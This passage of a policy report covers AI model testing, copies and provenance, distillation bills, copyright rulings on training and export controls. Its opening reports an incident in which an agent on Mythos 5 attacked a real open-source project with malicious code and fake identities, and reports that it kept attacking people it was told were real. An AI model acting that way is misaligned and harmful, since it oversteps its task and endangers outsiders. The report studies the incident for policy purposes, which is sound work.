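| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agents' actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. Its investigation found that no harm had resulted, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

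Nobody disputes AISI's purpose. It explains why the developers let AISI run their models without the usual filters, and it is good evidence that no one at the institute wanted to attack a software project. But it made no difference to the maintainer, who had to deal with the same code and fake accounts that a criminal might have used.

AISI's staff were trying to measure the models, while the agents' actions served to complete their assigned task. Offences that require intent fit this case badly, because no person intended the attack. It is better to ask whether AISI should have foreseen the attack and whether its precautions were reasonable.

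A purpose exemption would have covered the whole exercise, while a conditional exemption might not have, depending on its conditions. A rule that required only a secure "sandbox" would have been satisfied, because the agents never broke out of the isolated machines on which AISI ran them. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. An official writing conditions a year earlier might easily have made the same mistake, which is a reason for authorisations to expire when testers move to a more capable model.

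In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, by contrast, the internet connection was a mistake. According to Anthropic's later analysis, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A condition banning internet access would have made AISI change its plan in advance. It would not have prevented Anthropic's error, but it would have made that error a breach regardless of motive.

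A rule triggered by contact with outsiders would have covered AISI's test, whereas a rule that applied only after harm would not, because the maintainer happened to be careful. The contact rule could also require a prompt report. AISI published its report voluntarily on 4 August, a week after it discovered the problem.

### "It is only a test"

In October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. For AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who were part of the evaluation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

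The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one of the experiments, in which researchers edited the summary the model received of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The edit did not reduce the rate of attacks.

When Anthropic replayed one of the original runs from a chosen point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Even in the original evaluation, with the filters off, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned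 actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%.

These findings weaken the argument that tests should be treated leniently because behaviour in a test isn't real behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A regulator could apply the same principle to the people running the test. If a test could affect outsiders, the tester's belief that everything was simulated should count for little unless the tester had checked it.

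AISI (2026) similarly concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. It has since worked on security, isolation and monitoring. It now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time, and it is adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to wrongly believe that it had to go beyond the task to succeed.

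### Protecting honest testers

A tester's purpose still matters in deciding how the law should treat the people responsible. AISI disclosed what had happened, worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted others who were affected. It also planned an outside review by METR. If AISI were prosecuted after doing this, other evaluators would have a reason to keep quiet or run easier tests.

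Testing can shrink quickly even without a legal threat. eWeek reports that after the incident, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and withheld a newer model from UK pre-release testing. Some caution was sensible until the evaluators had improved their controls. But outside testers who get little time or access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and a developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose ones that will find less.

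The law could protect an authorised tester from prosecution for making or holding a dangerous model without granting complete immunity. The tester would have to keep to the conditions of the authorisation and report accidents promptly. Anyone outside the test who suffered a loss could still claim compensation, as under the EU's rules for real-world trials. A government institute could afford to pay, but a university group testing a powerful hacking model might not be able to, so an authorisation might also have to require insurance.

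## What counts as a copy of a model

If an authorised tester has to delete an altered model after the test, that requirement plainly covers the file the tester trained. It is less clear whether it covers a compressed version on a colleague's laptop, or a smaller model that learned from the tester's model but contains none of its weights. What counts as a copy also affects who has to document a model and who is responsible for it after an outsider has changed it.

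### Five ways to make one model from another

An identical copy is a file with the same numbers in the same order. An inspector can recognise one by its checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files give the same code, and changing even one number changes the code.

A compressed copy fails that check but behaves much like the original. Developers often compress a model by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Developers can also prune a model by deleting weights that contribute little.

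Fine-tuning starts from the copied weights and adjusts them. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file, so a fine-tuner can publish the add-on without distributing a copy of the model.

Merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones with the same structure. The simplest method averages them, so a weight that is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in another becomes 0.6. This takes almost no computation, and the merged model may have some of the skills of each original model.

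A distilled model has weights of its own, and no number in its file need come from the teacher's.

### One developer, one model

The European Commission counts computation over a single model life cycle, and it applies the same life cycle to the developer's other duties. A developer that compresses or fine-tunes its own model must keep the original's documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks.

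Distillation does not fit this scheme well. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A student model may have had its own large pre-training run, and the guidelines do not settle whether such a model belongs to the teacher's life cycle.

The duties on general-purpose models start when the developer places the model on the market, that is, when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Examples include opening an online service, uploading the weights for download, and copying the model onto a customer's own computers. A developer can copy the weights between its own servers any number of times without triggering the duties, but sending one copy to a customer triggers them. This is an activity test that depends on who receives the copy. However, the Commission also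 counts a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others.

A developer outside the EU can also shift the provider's duties to a customer through its terms. If the terms clearly bar customers from distributing or using the model in the EU, a customer who builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider.

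### When an outsider changes the model

When an outside company modifies a model using more than a third of the model's original training compute, the Commission treats this as a sign that the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that makes such a change becomes the provider of a new model. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

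A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Someone modifying the 70-billion-weight model without knowing its training compute would face a cutoff 63 times lower than someone who knew it, so modifiers have good reason to ask for the figure.

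The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat small and large models unequally. It also reasoned that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

This is optimistic, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A third of the training compute of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model is about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually uses 1% of the original compute, which is about a thirtieth of that threshold. Someone could therefore train away the model's refusals and stay far below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly,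 since the one-third threshold is only an indicator, but it concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original training compute. Under a literal reading of the rule, none of them would be a provider, even though together they would have nearly doubled the total compute.

Modifiers that cross the threshold need to document only their own changes and the data they used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

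California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, took a different approach. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it defined four kinds of "derivative":

- an unmodified copy;
- a copy changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

A fine-tuning run above that limit that also cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model, and the fine-tuner became its developer. The limit was 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's third, for a model that only just met the bill's threshold, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

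The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused catastrophic harm. The best argument for this is that the original developer is the last party able to take precautions before the weights spread. The best objection is that a company can't control what strangers do with published weights, so it might decide not to publish them.

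| Kind of copy | EU guidelines, same developer | EU guidelines, outside modifier | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same model | No new model | Derivative |
| Compressed | Same model | Almost never a new model, because compression takes little computation | Derivative |
| Fine-tuned | Same model | New model, usually only above a third of the original compute | Derivative, or a new covered model above the limit |
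| Merged | Same model | Unclear | Probably a derivative |
| Distilled | Unclear if the student had its own pre-training run | A separate model, without the teacher's training compute | Not a derivative, because it contains no copy |

It is unclear whether a merged model counts as a new model. An outsider who averages two published models does almost no computation, which suggests that it does not. But the Commission counts the computation used to train every model in a merger, so the result could exceed the systemic-risk threshold even if a hobbyist made it on a laptop.

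### The same numbers in different hands

Suppose the company with the fine-tuned security model has a backup on a second server, the safety team has a copy for testing, and a departing engineer has stolen a third copy. All three have the same checksum. Nothing in the weights records why a copy exists, and anyone with the file can delete a label attached to it. The purpose of the engineer's copy depends on whether the engineer uses it in an attack, sells it or just keeps it.

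In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose that the law require whoever trains a model to define its purpose, and restrict the model's use to that purpose from then on. They start from a principle of EU data-protection law, under which an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. The principle loses much of its force once the organisation has anonymised the data or trained a model on it. The model might then be reused to score insurance customers or screen job applicants.

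The proposal is most convincing for a narrow model with few holders. If a hospital trained a model to detect depression and an insurer started using it to set prices, an inspector could examine the insurer's contracts, software and staff. Having obtained the model lawfully would not be a defense. The proposal is much less convincing for a general-purpose model. A developer could declare a purpose so broad that it excluded nothing, while a narrow one would prohibit most of the uses people value. The proposal would also do little about a stolen copy, because the thief is already breaking the law and the regulator may not know where the copy is.

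Developers can try to achieve something similar with licences that, for example, allow only research or forbid military use. The evidence that these restrictions hold is thin. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) cites a report that someone had used Meta's Llama 3.1 for military operations, in breach of its licence. Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them, so a licence may not bind someone who receives the weights from a licensee. Copyright could bind people who never agreed to the licence, but it isn't settled whether it protects weights, which an automated process produces.

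EU law gives developers a reason not to restrict what their models are used for. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use. It does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, so the licence could probably ban using the model to attack power grids.

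### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company that has breached a licence may claim that it trained its model itself. Nikolić and colleagues designed a way to test this by only sending prompts to the model. The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester then repeats this with unrelated "control" models, because any two language models sometimes agree.

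The test classifies a suspect model as a descendant of the possible parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control model. The tester tightens the statistical threshold to allow for making many comparisons. If the suspect agrees with the parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300, it is classified as a descendant, because a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. A result of 305 against 300 would not be enough.

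The researchers tried the test on more than 600 small models from the public site Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95% of the pairs it flagged were parent and child, and it found 80 to 90% of the true pairs. If true pairs were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

Two independent models can look related because they learned from similar data, particularly in a narrow field such as medicine. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test. A company that knew how the test worked might alter its model's outputs to reduce the match, and the researchers left that problem to others.

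A merged model has several parents, so a test that finds only one gives an incomplete answer. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that looks for all of a model's ancestors. The main measure is how often the method identifies every ancestor, across 455 models with up to three generations of descent.

An inspector with the suspect model's weights can look for a fingerprint, a pattern that survives modification. Some fingerprints occur naturally, such as the one *SELF* (2025) describes, which is based on mathematical properties of the tables of weights. It recognised a merged model and all six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 that the researchers tried, while older methods missed some of the fine-tuned versions. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports similarity scores close to 1 between models and their fine-tuned descendants,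 while two older methods gave clearly lower scores for some pairs.

Developers can also fingerprint a model before release by training it to answer certain questions in a distinctive way. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) found that nearly all of a planted code survived further training on three sets of instructions. The code also survived compression to 4 bits, but weakened when the researchers deleted a large share of the weights at random.

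Another planted fingerprint, tested in *EverTracer* (2025), did worse. Researchers pruned 5% or 20% of a model's weights, depending on the method, and the fingerprint's success rate fell below 30% under three of the four methods. The chance that a fingerprinted model scored higher than a clean one stayed above 74%, which the paper calls strong and reliable. But random guessing would score 50%, and a court would probably want better evidence before deciding that a company had stolen a model.

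These tests provide evidence about an activity, the building of one model from another. A positive result is the same whether the copier was a thief, a licensed customer or a safety researcher.

### Looking for the teacher

Distillation is harder to detect because the student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that examining the student alone was unreliable, but comparing it with an earlier version of itself worked well. The method measures each version's average error in predicting text written by a possible teacher. If the error falls by 0.5 from the earlier version to the later one on teacher A's text, but by only 0.1 on teacher B's, the later version probably trained on A's text.

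The researchers distilled students from three known teachers, kept the 19 that had improved, and used the method to identify each one's teacher from four candidates. It was correct for all 19. Without the comparison, the same measure was right about 29% of the time for one teacher and never for the other two.

Nineteen correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. Each student also learned from only one teacher, in the last stage of training, whereas a company might use several teachers at different stages. A regulator would also need an earlier version of the model and the probabilities that both versions assign to words, which a company might not provide. In tests on real models, the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek-R1, but the researchers acknowledge that commercial models may have learned from one another, which makes such results hard to interpret.

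Other tests need less from the suspect model but more work from the auditor. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train "shadow" models, some on the teacher's written reasoning and some only on correct answers, and check which group the suspect resembles. Their test identified every distilled model at a setting that should wrongly flag 2% of models that weren't distilled. They tried it with only one teacher and one family of students.

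A developer can also prepare in advance by watermarking its model's text with a slight statistical bias, set by a secret key, that a student model may pick up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests how often this leads to false accusations. With the threshold set at 5%, the method should wrongly accuse about 5% of models that never learned from the teacher, and the measured rates broadly matched the chosen thresholds. The risk of error is therefore known, but an official who tested 200 innocent models at that threshold would expect to accuse ten. Rawat and colleagues also cite research showing that later training can weaken or remove such watermarks.

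### What Congress would forbid

American politicians took up distillation in 2026 after developers reported that it was happening on a large scale. According to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024.

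Existing law covers distillation poorly, because each thing a distiller does can look like ordinary use. Copyright generally doesn't protect machine-written text, and a public chatbot's answers aren't secret. Developers' terms usually forbid training rival models on the answers, but Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, points out that a company that buys the answers from a broker hasn't agreed to those terms. The main US law against computer break-ins doesn't help much either, because the Supreme Court read it in 2021 as restricting which parts of a system a person may enter, rather than their reasons for entering. Sokhansanj thinks it might still apply to someone who returns under a false name after the developer cuts off their access.

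Two bills would add a purpose test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in April, and the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act*, from August, define a "model extraction attack" in nearly the same words. It is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another" AI model. The extraction must also do at least one of the following:

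- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

An enforcer would therefore need to prove both a purpose and an act. Someone in China who uses a false account to get help with homework commits one of the acts but isn't training a model.

Both bills let officials infer purpose from circumstances such as the volume and pattern of the queries, their concentration on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and timing that matches the development of another model. This is a test of objective purpose, and the evidence is better than for most training runs because the developer that receives the queries has records of them. The hardest cases would be researchers who test models. A group that sends 50,000 coding questions to compare models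 also produces a high volume of queries concentrated on one ability, but it probably wouldn't use coordinated accounts or release its own model soon afterwards.

The third act gives private companies a lot of power, because each developer decides in its terms what is forbidden. By changing its terms of service, an American company could change which foreign firms the government may punish. This power matters more because the bills reach beyond China and Russia. Their definitions of a person or entity "of concern" include any foreign one that carries out such an attack, so a French start-up that trained on an American model's answers in breach of the developer's terms could qualify.

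Neither bill makes distillation a crime. Under the House bill as introduced, the government would publish a list of attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The president could also freeze the attackers' American assets. The Senate bill makes the export listing and the freeze mandatory unless the president waives them. That seems harsh for the French start-up. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill as a starting point but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

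The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, and some of these details may have changed. Tiwari reports that both bills were still in committee in November. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a third bill, which would have the government's standards agency work with industry to define distillation attacks, and write voluntary standards for stopping them.

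Distillation's contribution to Chinese models is also uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Sokhansanj is more doubtful, because DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models, yet Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the exchanges to it, against 13 million to MiniMax. If a small amount of distillation is enough to improve a model much, the number of queries will be poor evidence of purpose. If distillation adds little, the bills would punish conduct that matters less than Congress thinks.

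Neither bill would cover American companies that distil each other's models. Tiwari proposes a federal law against large-scale extraction designed to replicate a competitor's model, while protecting research and product comparison. The law would build on a case in which a company's competitors had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from its public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that using a bot to take more than any person feasibly could might be improper. Sokhansanj doubts that this reasoning extends to distillation, since the case also involved a proprietary database and claims of copied code. Distilling competitors' models is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

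## Copyright cases on the purpose of training

Copyright covers most of the books, photographs, songs and news stories that developers copy to train a model. Several countries make exceptions for copying for particular purposes. When an author sues, the developer usually claims one of these exceptions, and a judge then has to decide what the training was for.

### Exceptions that depend on purpose

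The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends or correlations. The United States relies on fair use, which judges assess by weighing four factors.

| Law | Purpose that can excuse copying | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Scientific research by a research organisation | Lawful access to the work |
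| EU, Article 4 | Text and data mining by anyone, for any reason | Lawful access, and the owner has not opted out |
| Japan | Any purpose except enjoying what the work expresses | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore | Computational data analysis | Lawful access, and no other use of the copy |
| India | Private or personal use, including research | The dealing must be fair |
| United States | No fixed list, but a new purpose helps | The nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on its market |

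Article 3 combines a purpose test with a test of who is doing the copying. Article 4 is closer to an activity test, because it lets companies mine works for profit. Singapore's exception is similar. Its definition of computational data analysis includes using works as examples to improve a program, which describes training quite well. A website's terms can't override the exception.

Japan's rule requires a closer look at the developer's aims. Training on a million novels to learn how sentences work would qualify. Fine-tuning a model on one illustrator's pictures so that it reproduces them probably would not, because the developer wants people to enjoy the pictures.

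In American fair use law, "purpose" mostly means the function of the new use compared with the original work's. A use is "transformative" if it serves a different function. The first factor is therefore a test of objective purpose, and a developer with admirable motives can still fail it.

### Who counts as a researcher

LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free list of 5.85 billion links to online images, each paired with a description. The list doesn't include the images themselves, but LAION had to download them to check that the descriptions matched, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) explains. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one of his photographs and lost twice in Hamburg, most recently on appeal in December 2025.

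The appeal court accepted that LAION could use Germany's version of Article 3. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* attributes this to LAION's status as a non-commercial association that exists to do AI research. The evidence was mostly public, including the association's stated purpose and its free release of the dataset, so the court did not need LAION's internal emails.

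Companies later used the dataset to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. According to photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026), the court treated even this commercial use as "applied research", and a German artists' group called the ruling a guide to getting round copyright. The group worries that a non-profit can collect the works and a company can then sell what it makes from them. German law partly guards against this by excluding a research organisation from its research exception if a company both has decisive influence over the organisation and gets preferential access to its results. A dataset that anyone can download gives no one preferential access, though companies with thousands of chips can do far more with it than most universities.

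LAION would have won even without its research status, because the court also applied Germany's version of Article 4. The picture agency that displayed the photograph had validly reserved its rights, but not in a form that the court considered machine-readable. This second ground depended on the format of the notice rather than on anyone's purpose. The court left open what format an owner needs today.

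The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the ruling.

### Research by a company with a product

OpenAI is a harder case for a research exception, because it sells access to the models it trains. But in July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the Indian news agency ANI. The judge provisionally held that storing the articles for training was fair dealing.

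ANI argued that the use was purely commercial. OpenAI answered that a private company's storage of text is private use, whatever it later sells. Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* reports that the judge accepted this because only the model had access to the stored text and the public could not view or download it. The judge also considered the research defence. Mishra's *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14* reports the judge's observation that training involves machine learning from stored works, including screening and organising them.

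That observation describes what OpenAI did with the articles but not its purpose. Any developer that trains a language model screens and organises text, so on this reasoning nearly all training would count as research, and an exception that depends on purpose would work much like an activity test. An American patent court took nearly the opposite view of Duke University, whose research lost its protection because it served the university's business.

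OpenAI admitted that it had stored the articles temporarily, so the main difficulty was legal. The two experts appointed by the court disagreed about whether storage for training infringed copyright. Arul George Scaria, a law professor, thought that it did not, while the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan thought that it did unless an exception applied.

This provisional result took 32 hearings, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OPCO LLC*. The findings do not bind the judge at trial. The judge also thought that an injunction could harm the public interest in developing AI, so purpose was not the only reason for refusing one. ANI has appealed. Its main argument, as summarised by Mishra (2026) in *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, is that Indian law lists specific exceptions, and that the private-use exception does not permit large-scale commercial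 exploitation. The appeal judges scheduled the next hearing for 5 December.

### Songs in the weights

An exception for analysis can excuse the copies that a developer makes while training a model, but it may not excuse a copy that remains in the finished model. Courts and scholars disagree about whether models contain such copies. Training sometimes fits the weights so closely to a passage that the model can reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation, although no one can find the passage by reading the weights.

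GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine authors. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. The models often assigned the words probabilities close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will complete a 20-token line about 82% of the time, a rate that luck or a general sense of how songs go can't explain. At 50% per token, it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

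The Munich judges held that a copy doesn't have to be readable to infringe copyright. They also held that the text and data mining exception covers temporary copies made for analysis, but not copies that stay in a model, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains. OpenAI therefore lost because of what its models retained, regardless of why it trained them.

In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs in the case, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Fairly simple prompts produced recognisable versions of the songs, which the judges compared with the originals themselves. Suno argued that users' prompts were responsible for the results and that American fair use protected its training in the United States. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich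 court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the judges applied American law directly and rejected the fair use defence. They ordered Suno to stop using the songs for training in the United States and to stop offering the model in Germany.

OpenAI has appealed, and the Suno judgment was not yet enforceable when the court issued it. Critics of the rulings, whose view Pinsent Masons summarises, say that a model stores information in scattered fragments and assembles a text only when someone prompts it. A compressed music file also contains no audible song until a program decodes it, but decoding reliably reproduces that song, whereas a developer can't recover most of a model's training data from the model. Even if the Munich court is right about famous lyrics, its reasoning may not apply to an obscure article that appeared once in the training data.

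If the court is right, whoever copies the weights also copies the songs. A developer would also find it hard to tell in advance whether its training was lawful. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the Suno ruling treats unlicensed training as infringement if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. A developer can check this only by testing the finished model.

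### A library and a training set

Anthropic built a digital library by scanning printed books it had bought and downloading millions of others from pirate websites. A group of authors sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training on books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not.

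The judge inferred the library's purpose from Anthropic's conduct. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) recounts that the company kept pirated books in its "central library of all the books in the world" even after deciding not to train on them. Training could not explain why it kept those books, just as scientific research could not explain all of Japan's whaling. The ruling did not decide whether a company may download pirated books solely for training and then delete them.

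Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The court approved the settlement in July 2026. It covers past copying of the listed books but not Claude's answers.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. Like Anthropic, Meta had downloaded pirated books. Chhabria held that because training was transformative, so was the downloading that made it possible. Alsup had held that training did not excuse Anthropic's pirated library. The facts were not identical, since the library was central to the case against Anthropic, but the judges also disagreed about whether to treat a download as an act with its own purpose or as a step towards training.

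The judges also disagreed about competition. Alsup compared the authors' fear of rival books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought that a model could flood the market with such books and that this would often make training unlawful. Meta still won because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to their own sales, rather than because of its purpose. In Chhabria's words, quoted by McDermott, they had "made the wrong arguments". The authors are still suing Meta for allegedly uploading books to others through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

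### A rival search engine

Purpose mattered more to the outcome of *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, the first federal appeals ruling on fair use and AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in judgments. ROSS, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on material derived from thousands of these headnotes. In September 2026 the appeals court held that this was not fair use.

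The court concluded that ROSS used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters did, helping people find relevant law, even though ROSS never showed them to its customers. ROSS marketed its service as an alternative to Westlaw and admitted that it aimed to replace it. ROSS could also have trained its system on the judgments themselves, which are free to copy, but headnotes were easier to use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court on this point: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

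The evidence was strong, but the result also depended on how broadly the court described the purpose. ROSS could say that it copied headnotes to teach a computer which passages answer a question, which is a different activity from reading them. The appeals judges considered the purpose of the finished product. Alsup had focused on the training itself, which he compared to a person reading books and learning from them. Anthropic's training might look less transformative if it were described by its product, because a chatbot can write things that people would otherwise buy from authors.

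The appeals court avoided that question by noting that ROSS's system could not generate new text, so its ruling doesn't decide the cases about chatbots. Harm to the market for headnotes, including a growing market for licensing them as training data, also counted against ROSS.

### Getting the evidence

American plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records before trial. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers have used such records to argue that Anthropic meant Claude to reproduce their lyrics. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*, the publishers allege that Anthropic and its temporary workers asked Claude for lyrics while developing it, and that the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records of Claude's use over nine days in 2023.

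Records like these prove less than the publishers suggest. A worker who asks a model for lyrics might be rewarding it for getting them right, or checking whether it copies them so that the company can prevent copying. A judge would want to know what Anthropic did with the answers, as with the hacking exercises that can be used for either testing or training.

Anthropic says that it trained on lyrics to help Claude understand human language. Judge Eumi Lee heard fair use arguments on 21 October but did not rule. *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at another hearing nine days later, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the kinds of output at issue. The judge lacked some of the facts even with internal records and lawyers on both sides.

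Claimants in Europe generally have much weaker rights to an opponent's documents. A publisher of Hungarian news websites, Like Company, accused Google of training its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had used these articles. Publishers object that they can't get this evidence. In GreatReporter's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the European Publishers Council argues that a lack of evidence of use doesn't necessarily mean that no use occurred.

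Szpunar added that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) notes that the advocate general would still allow for exceptional cases. On this view, a developer's reasons for training would rarely matter. The view doesn't directly contradict the Munich rulings, which concerned works that stayed in the model, but it gives developers a more favorable default rule.

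The advocate general's advice about chatbot answers gives weight to the company's aims. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were built into its business model, or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures to prevent them. Weak safeguards could therefore make a provider liable even if no one could prove its aims, as with the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes. The opinion doesn't bind the Court, which Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google*, expected to rule within months.

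Judges can therefore classify training by purpose, especially when the parties admit what they copied or when internal records show what a company did with the copies. But this can take years. LAION created its dataset in 2021, and the German courts were still considering it five years later. Delay does less damage in copyright, where money can usually repair the harm. Judge Lee gave the availability of that remedy as her reason in March 2025 for refusing to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued.

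## Export controls based on end use

Export law has to consider purpose before goods leave the country, because a judge could take years to decide what they were for, and by then a foreign army may have them. It uses purpose tests and activity tests together.

A list-based control is an activity test. The government publishes technical specifications, and anyone whose product matches one needs a licence to send it to certain countries, regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list. It classes AI chips partly by "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, which an exporter can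 calculate from a data sheet.

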